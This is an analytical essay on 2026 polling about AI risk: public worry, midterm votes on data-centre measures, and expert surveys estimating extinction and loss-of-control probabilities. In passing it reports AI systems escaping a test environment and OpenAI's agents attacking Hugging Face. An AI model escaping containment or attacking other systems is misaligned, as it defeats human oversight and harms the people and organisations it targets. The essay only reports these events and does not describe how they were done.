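| **May–June 2026** | Agree that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | 22% |
| **May–June 2026** | Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| **September 2026** | See at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
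| **September 2026** | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Most of the difference between the last four rows probably comes from the questions, so it doesn't show that fear of extinction more than doubled over the summer. A person who gives extinction a 10% chance can consistently tell Jain's pollsters that it isn't likely, Politico's that the risk is moderate, and Quinnipiac's that she is very concerned. The statement that everyone will die is even harder to accept, because it leaves no room for luck or for success in making a superintelligence safe, so the 22% who agreed with it are a poor measure of how many people take the risk seriously.

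The public has probably become more worried about losing control of AI in 2026, but it is unclear how much more. Our World in Data, a research publication, points out that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare. The best evidence would be a poll that asked the same question about AI acting on its own, in the same words, before and after the summer.

Polls show different trends in concern about AI. YouGov found that concern about extinction fell between 2023 and late 2024, then rose after March 2025. In late September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a further increase in concern about AI. But Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from 55% in March. People who learn that an AI system has escaped a test environment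 may worry more about humanity's future without changing their view of how AI will affect their daily lives.

Even if worry about loss of control rose, it is hard to say whether the incidents caused the increase, because warnings from company leaders also received heavy coverage in the same weeks. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought the leaders who warned that AI could kill humanity believed their own warnings, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful.

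### Where people worry less

Concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it than in the United States, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries and 16% in South Korea. But most South Koreans said they were equally concerned and excited.

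Europeans give mixed answers. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 28% of adults thought AI's risks were greater than its benefits, 14% thought the opposite, and the largest group thought the two were equal. The European Commission's 2024 Eurobarometer survey found that 62% of people in the EU viewed robots and AI at work positively, and that 84% thought these technologies needed careful management to protect workers' privacy. Neither survey is directly comparable with Pew's.

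The gap between China and the West looks even larger. In a 2024 survey by the market research company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products and services that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The communications firm Edelman reported in 2025 that 72% of people in China trusted AI, against 32% in the United States. Both companies rely mainly on online panels, which in China include too many educated city dwellers, who may have gained more from technology than others. Some respondents may also be reluctant to criticise something their government promotes. Chinese people are probably more positive about AI than Americans, but by less than these surveys suggest.

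Several plausible reasons could explain lower worry in parts of Asia, but none fits every country. People in China have seen new technology arrive alongside rapidly rising incomes, so they may expect AI to make them richer too. Japan and South Korea have shrinking workforces, which could make machines that replace workers seem less of a threat. That can't explain lower worry in India, where millions of young people enter the job market every year.

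Low awareness and trust in regulation may be more important reasons for India's low worry about AI. Only 14% of Indians in Pew's 2025 survey had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans, and 89% trusted their country to regulate it effectively. If low awareness is the reason, Indians may become more worried as they learn more, but if trust is the reason, their worry may stay low as long as that trust lasts.

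Part of the difference may also come from how people answer surveys. Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson found in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (1995) that Japanese and Chinese students chose the middle of a scale more often than Americans did. The effect was small, so it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between South Korea and the United States.

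### How use and worry can rise together

Americans have been using AI more, but their opinion of it has worsened. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who told Quinnipiac they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, although Pew changed its question between the two surveys.

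In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that people who had never used AI were more negative about it than the public as a whole, which suggests that worry about AI does not depend on using it. Among those who had seen others use it but had not used it themselves, 62% expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults.

AI use and public worry can both rise even if users always worry less than non-users. Suppose, as an invented example, that a third of adults use AI at first, and that 35% of users and 45% of non-users are worried. Then about 42% of all adults are worried. Later, half of adults use AI, and bad news has raised worry to 45% among users and 60% among non-users. Now 52.5% of all adults are worried, although users still worry less than non-users and using AI need not have made anyone worried.

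Using AI doesn't reliably reassure people, however. Gottfried and colleagues report that adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. Yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. People judged their own knowledge, so the gap may partly arise because worried people follow the news more closely.

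People can also find AI useful and still think it will be bad for society. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said chatbots hurt it, while 40% expected AI to harm society and 31% expected it to harm them personally. An accountant might save an hour a day with a chatbot but fear that firms will need fewer accountants once every accountant uses one. Giving it up alone would not help her, because her colleagues would keep using chatbots and the job market would be no better.

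Some people probably use AI because they feel they have to. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, where managers may require it or workers may fear seeming slower than their coworkers. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% of Americans had used AI for research, but only 21% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time.

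## Whether public worry is strong enough to move policy

Campaigners for AI rules often argue that a politician who slowed AI down would be giving voters what they want, since about two-thirds of Americans think it is moving too fast. Sceptics reply that telling a pollster you are worried takes no effort. Just before the November 2026 midterms, some sceptics cited an NBC News poll in which only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

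A majority can hold an opinion without affecting an election. Suppose 70 of every 100 voters want stricter AI rules, but only two of those 70 would change their vote over the issue. If three of the other 30 would change theirs to stop the rules, a candidate who supports the rules gains two votes and loses three.

### When rules have a price

Pollsters can better test how strongly people support a policy by naming a drawback in the question. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development. But people who already think AI is moving too fast would hardly see slower development as a drawback, and some of them may have seen it as another benefit.

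In *Fox News Poll*, Balara (2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage AI's risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly surveyed 1,001 registered voters, so partisan bias isn't an obvious explanation for the result. However, the careful option didn't say that America would fall behind, so voters who thought the country could be careful and still stay ahead had no reason to choose speed.

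Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, came closer to making people choose between safety and America's lead in AI. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Even with this wording, more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though they were less supportive than Democrats. A year earlier, the firm had found majorities both for stricter rules and for keeping America's lead. Voters seem to want both, and to choose safety if they can't have both. But the question didn't specify what losing the lead would mean, and people could answer differently if they had just read that China might gain better cyberweapons.

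AP-NORC's September poll also suggests that the public cares less about rivalry with China than policymakers in Washington do. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

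None of these polls asked about a specific cost, and naming one can change answers a great deal. RealClearPolling cites a Politico poll from early 2026 in which 37% of people would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell by more than a third, to 23%, if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. Nobody knows how many of the 80% who favoured safety rules in Gallup's poll would still want them if they cost $5 a month.

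Voters also disagree about who should write the rules. In the Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A member of Congress who proposes a federal AI law can say that most voters want caution, but only about a quarter of voters chose Congress as the regulator.

### What people choose when proposals vary

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested preferences for AI regulation with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals, three pairs each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Before seeing the proposals for each field, they read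 a short text on AI's benefits and risks in that field.

Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random so that they could isolate the effect of each one.

The aim mattered most. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, roughly four times the difference made by who wrote the rules or where they applied. But this average includes the 43% or so of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. In the other 57%, the gap must have been about 21 points (12 ÷ 0.57), which means people chose safety over innovation about 60% of the time.

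This is a clear preference, but it is well short of the 80% in Gallup's and Fox News's polls. The gap may be partly because the main results include people who failed an attention check, and random answers pull the figure towards 50%. Innovation also sounds more attractive than "rapid development".

The average also doesn't show how many people feel strongly. Participants would choose safety about 60% of the time if about a fifth always chose it and the rest chose at random, or if everyone leaned slightly towards it. A politician has more to fear from a fifth of voters who won't change their minds than from a whole electorate with a mild preference. Each person made nine choices, so checking how consistently individuals chose safety would help distinguish these cases.

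The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was modest in India, and in China it was too small to rule out chance. People in five of the seven countries favoured international rules over national ones, but Chinese participants preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes public pressure will push the two leading AI powers towards an agreement.

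People who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable favoured safety more strongly than others did. This gives little support to the idea that an uncertain public would rather wait. It doesn't prove that uncertainty makes people cautious, because the researchers didn't vary how predictable AI seemed. Well-educated, high-earning professionals and managers favoured safety less strongly than other people. Many politicians and their advisers come from this group, so they may underestimate how much caution the public wants.

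Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and the market, doesn't match what Americans want. Their results support this for the workplace, policing and warfare, but they did not ask about rules to keep frontier developers from losing control of their systems. Also, people's preference for one proposal over another doesn't show that they would punish a government for ignoring that preference.

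### Where AI ranks among voters' issues

Whether voters treated AI as an important issue in the midterms depends heavily on how pollsters asked. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, a pollster's review of the elections, collected these results:

| What voters said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Data centres influenced my vote "a lot" or "some"** | TrueDot, asked directly | 57% |
| **AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor** | NBC News exit poll | 56% |
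| **Data centres influenced my vote "a lot" or "some"** | TrueDot, after asking whether they had any influence | 33% |
| **AI data centres were crucial** | AP Voter Poll | about 25% |
| **Data centres should be Washington's priority in 2027** | TrueDot | 10% |
| **Data centres were the most important issue in my vote** | TrueDot | 3% |

The two TrueDot results on influence come from an experiment. The firm randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had any influence, and asked how much only if they said yes. Giving people an easy way to say no cut the share reporting an influence by 24 points, far more than chance could explain. Many voters seem to have agreed that data centres mattered mainly because the question assumed it.

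OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and would benefit if politicians thought data centres were a minor issue, but NBC's October poll also found that 3% ranked them first. Climate Power, an advocacy group on the other side, reported that battleground voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on data centres by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). That result shows which party voters preferred on the issue, but not whether the issue decided their vote.

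Other issues mattered more to voters. In NBC's exit poll, about nine in ten voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and nearly as many said the same of the cost of living. The war in Iran and immigration enforcement also ranked well above AI and data centres. In a Pew survey before the election, the economy was the top issue for voters overall (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Still, as Reason points out, 3% is a lot for an issue that almost nobody would have named in 2024.

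These figures probably overstate how many people voted because of AI safety. NBC combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of losing control of AI would have given the same answer.

Voters who did care about AI safety also had little chance to show it with their votes, because the parties differed little on the issue. In AP-NORC's poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but many people trusted neither party on AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour). The parties' average scores were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

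### What the midterms showed

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. Lundry counted 47, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 and reported the same single exception, in Harwood, North Dakota. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four council decisions to rezone land for data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

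Most of these measures had real consequences, so their results are harder to dismiss than poll answers. But the communities weren't typical of the country. Wilmington, for example, voted on its rezonings because residents had already collected enough signatures to force a vote. The wording mattered here too. Restrictions won 81% on average when voters were asked whether they wanted data centres locally, but only 51% when the measure proposed a procedure, such as adopting zoning, without mentioning data centres. A law on frontier AI would consist largely of procedures for testing and reporting, so it might attract less support.

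It is less clear whether data centres changed who won office. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race after running ads that called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio", and CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed a local data centre voted for him. Democrats who took tough positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Democrats did well overall, and those who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that so many Republicans had also turned against data centres that the issue no longer set Democrats apart.

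Party loyalty also limited the effect. Lundry notes that 62% of Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data centre in their community. Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI. This does not suggest that voters punished them for those records unless such records were less common among the Republicans who won.

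Campaign money is another sign of how seriously people take an issue, although here it mostly reflects the views of a few donors. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $79 million for or against AI across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The widely quoted $250 million also includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which was about $170 million according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026).

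The AI money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The biggest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't a vote against regulation. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called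 her "Data Center Darline."

Most Republicans backed by either network lost, so their defeats are better evidence about the election year than about AI. Win rates can also overstate donors' influence, because donors can raise them by backing candidates who are certain to win. White found that Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency group, won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones.

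The backlash changed how the industry behaved. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were already changing their tactics before the election, and in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public opinion can therefore influence politics without deciding many races, if candidates and donors expect it to matter.

### Why a data centre is easier to fight than a loss of control

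People may oppose data centres for reasons other than worry about AI itself. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) listed electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction among voters' concerns. In TrueDot's survey, 23% gave higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, and 15% named harms from AI. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier.

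In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters were more opposed to data centres closer to home. They split evenly on data centres nationally, with 40% in favour and 40% opposed, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

Polls differ even on local opposition to data centers. Exit polls put it at 76%, but less than three weeks later, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gave a much lower figure. Differences in question wording and in who took part probably explain much of the gap, since few voters would have changed their minds that quickly.

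People who object to a data centre also have a specific project to oppose and a local official who can refuse permission. In October 2026, people protested outside the municipal building in Kenilworth, New Jersey, against a CoreWeave data centre. A small group that wanted restrictions on AI gathered outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, but a city council has much less power over how OpenAI trains a model than over local construction.

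The greatest difference may be that a town can succeed alone. If it refuses a data centre, its residents avoid the noise and the pressure on their water supply whatever other towns do. A state that restrains its own developers is still exposed to a dangerous system built elsewhere, which is the collective action problem Olson described. A town's refusal doesn't solve that problem, because the company can build in another town and train the same model there. If enough towns refused, AI development might slow, but the shortage of computing power would also affect medical software and other uses that few people fear.

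In one day, voters in a few dozen American communities cast about 190,000 votes to restrict data centres, more than twice the number of signatures the Statement on Superintelligence had gathered worldwide by mid-2026. The comparison exaggerates the voters' commitment, because they were already at the polls and some voted on several measures. But unlike the signatures, their votes could stop a project.

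### What an evening at Harvard can show

Campaigners might hope that people who knew more about the risk of losing control of AI would do more about it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in.

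About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before-and-after answers of 89. They asked people for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies went largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 did not change their answer.

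People who had heard little about the subject before changed their estimates most. Nine of those 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. This pattern is consistent with the arguments being new to some people and familiar to others, but the expert group is too small to draw much of a conclusion from.

These people gave different answers about an hour later, but the study can't show that the arguments caused the change, because it had no comparison group and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. It also can't show how long the change lasted, because nobody surveyed them again. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so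 that figure had little room to rise.

None of the questions covered what people were prepared to do. A better test would offer free tickets by lottery to people with no special interest in AI. Several months later, researchers could check whether winners were more likely than losers to have contacted a representative or given money to a campaign.

### Telling a firm preference from a passing answer

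Repeated interviews with the same people would be especially useful for testing how firm their views are. Suppose 80% say they want safety rules in January and 80% say so again in June. If their views are firm, almost nobody will have changed sides. But if each person has an 80% chance of saying yes each time, regardless of their earlier answer, 32% will have given different answers in the two interviews, even though the national total is the same. The political scientist Philip Converse found this kind of instability in the 1950s, when many Americans gave inconsistent answers to the same policy questions over several years. Most polls on AI use a new sample each time, so they can't detect it.

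Pollsters could also randomly vary the downsides of AI rules that respondents read about. Some might read that the rules would add $5 a month to their bills and others $50, or half might first read the strongest argument that the rules would benefit China. If support held up, it would be hard to dismiss as an answer people gave only because they saw no downside.

Researchers could test whether public worry about AI affects votes by asking people to choose between invented candidates who differ in party, economic policy and position on frontier AI. If a candidate's support for compulsory safety tests led even 3% of the other party's voters to cross over, politicians in close races would have a reason to notice.

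## What AI researchers and other professionals think of the risk

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey of AI researchers. People still quote its main result, that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. The group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and offered them $50 for taking part (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Of those contacted, 2,778 people, or 15%, responded.

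### How the wording moved the answers

Nearly all respondents answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The team also randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction.

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extremely bad long-run effects, "e.g. human extinction"** | 5% | 9% | 38% |
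| **AI advances causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"** | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| **The same, within 100 years** | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| **Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same** | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Extinction through loss of control over AI (last row) can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general (second row), because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high, and the gap between the two means is larger than chance would usually produce. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but naming a cause seems to have made extinction feel more likely.

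Wording mattered even more for dates. The combined forecasts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give it the same chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after they saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but their 5% estimate is better evidence that most of them won't rule out a disaster than of how likely a disaster is.

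### The dispute over who answered

A survey can also mislead when its respondents are unrepresentative. Kestin and Soares asked their self-selected Harvard audience almost the same question and got a median answer of about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure.

Critics suspect a milder form of this problem in the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many had an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some asked people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts also got some of its money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that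 has made AI risk a priority.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of people who answered one question reached the end. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part out of worry.

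This is a good answer to the charge that worried people produced the result, but a researcher who can't remember thinking about a subject has no expert judgement to offer on it, and her 5% may just mean "unlikely but possible". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, June 2026) may have the same problem. Its 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 70% (1 − 0.95^24). They surely overlap, which lowers that figure, and some experts may have been reluctant to write 1% or 0.1%.

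*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may have made experts more concerned, or those who were already concerned may have been more motivated to learn about them.

### What newer surveys found

A larger survey seemed to contradict AI Impacts' findings. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. When asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). The team concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

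But a researcher who worries most about misinformation, because it is already happening, can still give extinction a 5% chance. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4% named alignment and control, and smaller groups named advanced AI, safety or human disempowerment. Together these categories come to as much as 12%, slightly more than malicious use, although some answers may have been counted twice. The response rate was also low. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which matches the number who started the survey, but they analysed answers from about 4% of those invited.

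In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Yet the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 70% between 2016 and 2023.

The most detailed newer forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI could by then match or surpass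 the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 5%, because extinction would be worse than the catastrophe the panel considered and disempowerment need not kill anyone.

Experts can therefore become more worried just by expecting faster progress. If we ignore anything between the two scenarios, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the risk at 3.6%, and someone who gives it a 50% chance should put it at 6%. Some evidence suggests that experts have underestimated the pace. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by December the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

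Superforecasters used to be much less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, while the experts' was 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that AI benchmark progress has since been faster than participants expected, which is a reason not to prefer the lower estimate just because it came from superforecasters. By 2026, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, and experts put it at 62%.

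Researchers may also have changed their minds about how fast AI should progress. In 2023, 35% told AI Impacts they would feel most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progress were slower, while 38% said faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The summer's incidents may have changed some researchers' minds. But the AI Impacts question covered AI progress in general, and people who want most AI research to speed up can still want frontier developers to slow down.

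### Where experts and the public differ

Experts are much more hopeful than the public about what AI will do for their country. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 56% of AI experts expected a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute found a smaller gap in 2026, with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expecting a positive effect. The experts' answers nearly match, so most of the discrepancy comes from the public samples. The institute's public sample consisted largely of people who had taken part in earlier research and may have been unusually interested in AI. Pew's figure is probably closer to national opinion, since Annenberg's 2026 survey also found 17%.

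The two groups disagree less about harms. O'Donovan and colleagues found that their researchers and the British public had the same top three concerns, which were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. Members of the public on the institute's panel were less pessimistic than the experts about the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, giving it a 35% chance, compared with the experts' 62%.

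The public tends to prefer stricter rules than AI researchers do, even when the two groups make similar forecasts. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, which asked about AI that could feel and perceive. Both groups thought such AI would probably exist by 2100. However, 41% of the public and 17% of researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build it, and 66% of the public and 41% of researchers wanted immediate regulation. Fewer than a third of the public supported an outright government ban, which means that much of the difference was over milder measures.

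### Why optimists can still fear a catastrophe

Many AI researchers are optimistic about AI but still take the possibility of disaster seriously. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views.

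The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects rapid AI progress to bring larger benefits as well as larger dangers. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress was rapid and 1.65 million if it was slow. The median forecast for the life expectancy of Americans born in 2100 was 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress.

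Two experts could accept all these forecasts and still disagree about whether to hurry, because the expected gains and losses may be close. In the forecasts, rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that would kill at least 800 million of today's 8 billion people. By a rough calculation, that is an expected loss of at least 64 million lives, and saving 1.15 million people a year from the three diseases would take about 56 years to offset it. Counting longer lives would favour rapid progress, while counting the chance that the catastrophe killed everyone would favour slow progress.

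Experts may also be more hopeful because they chose to work on AI and many earn a good living from it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. They may still be right about the benefits, but their choices could put everyone at risk, whereas the patient in the example is risking only her own life.

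### Executives and officials

Company leaders mostly worry about risks to their own companies. In *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), the consulting firm BCG asked 2,360 executives in 16 markets to pick the three AI risks that concerned them most.

| Risk | Share choosing it | Change since 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Data privacy and cybersecurity** | 53% | −12 |
| **Lack of control or understanding of AI decisions** | 41% | −7 |
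| **Regulation and compliance** | 39% | −5 |
| **Technological failure** | 38% | +6 |
| **Geopolitical instability** | 17% | +10 |
| **Environmental impact** | 13% | +8 |

To a bank, "lack of control" may just mean being unable to explain why its software refused a loan, rather than losing control of an AI. Executives could pick only three risks, so anyone who added geopolitics had to drop something else, and the rises and falls in the table cancel out exactly. The falls at the top therefore don't prove that executives have become less worried. BCG, which sells advice on adopting AI, published these results in January, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

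Few reliable surveys cover security specialists, civil servants and legislators, even though they would have to write and enforce any rules. Newsweek's scores for members of Congress measure their public records, which may reflect their parties and donors as much as their own beliefs.

### Inside the frontier developers

In September 2026 several people who work on frontier models said publicly that they feared a catastrophe. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of training research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but worded their comments to the press to sound sensible. His post did not name them, so this claim rests on his word.

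Others gave their views under their names. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher put the risk above 10% within ten years.

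These statements show that some people inside the companies are seriously worried, but not how common that worry is. Zeteo listed nine experts, while the leading developers employ thousands of people. Someone who resigns in protest is probably more worried than the colleagues who stay, and safety researchers may have chosen their field because they were worried. But other employees may have the same fears and keep quiet to protect their jobs or shares. An outside group could get a much better estimate by running an anonymous poll of a random sample of staff at each company, and it could publish the results by type of job.

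### What to do when experts disagree

How a government combines experts' answers can change whether it should regulate now. In the earlier example, where a rule costs 10 and the danger costs 100, a government that notices a real danger only half the time should wait only if the danger's probability is below about 15%. For AI Impacts' first extinction question, the median answer of 5% would justify waiting, while the mean of 16.2% would justify regulating now. The median describes a typical researcher, but a government that considers every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the few who expect disaster could be correct. If the danger would cause a larger loss than in the example, the government should act at much lower probabilities.

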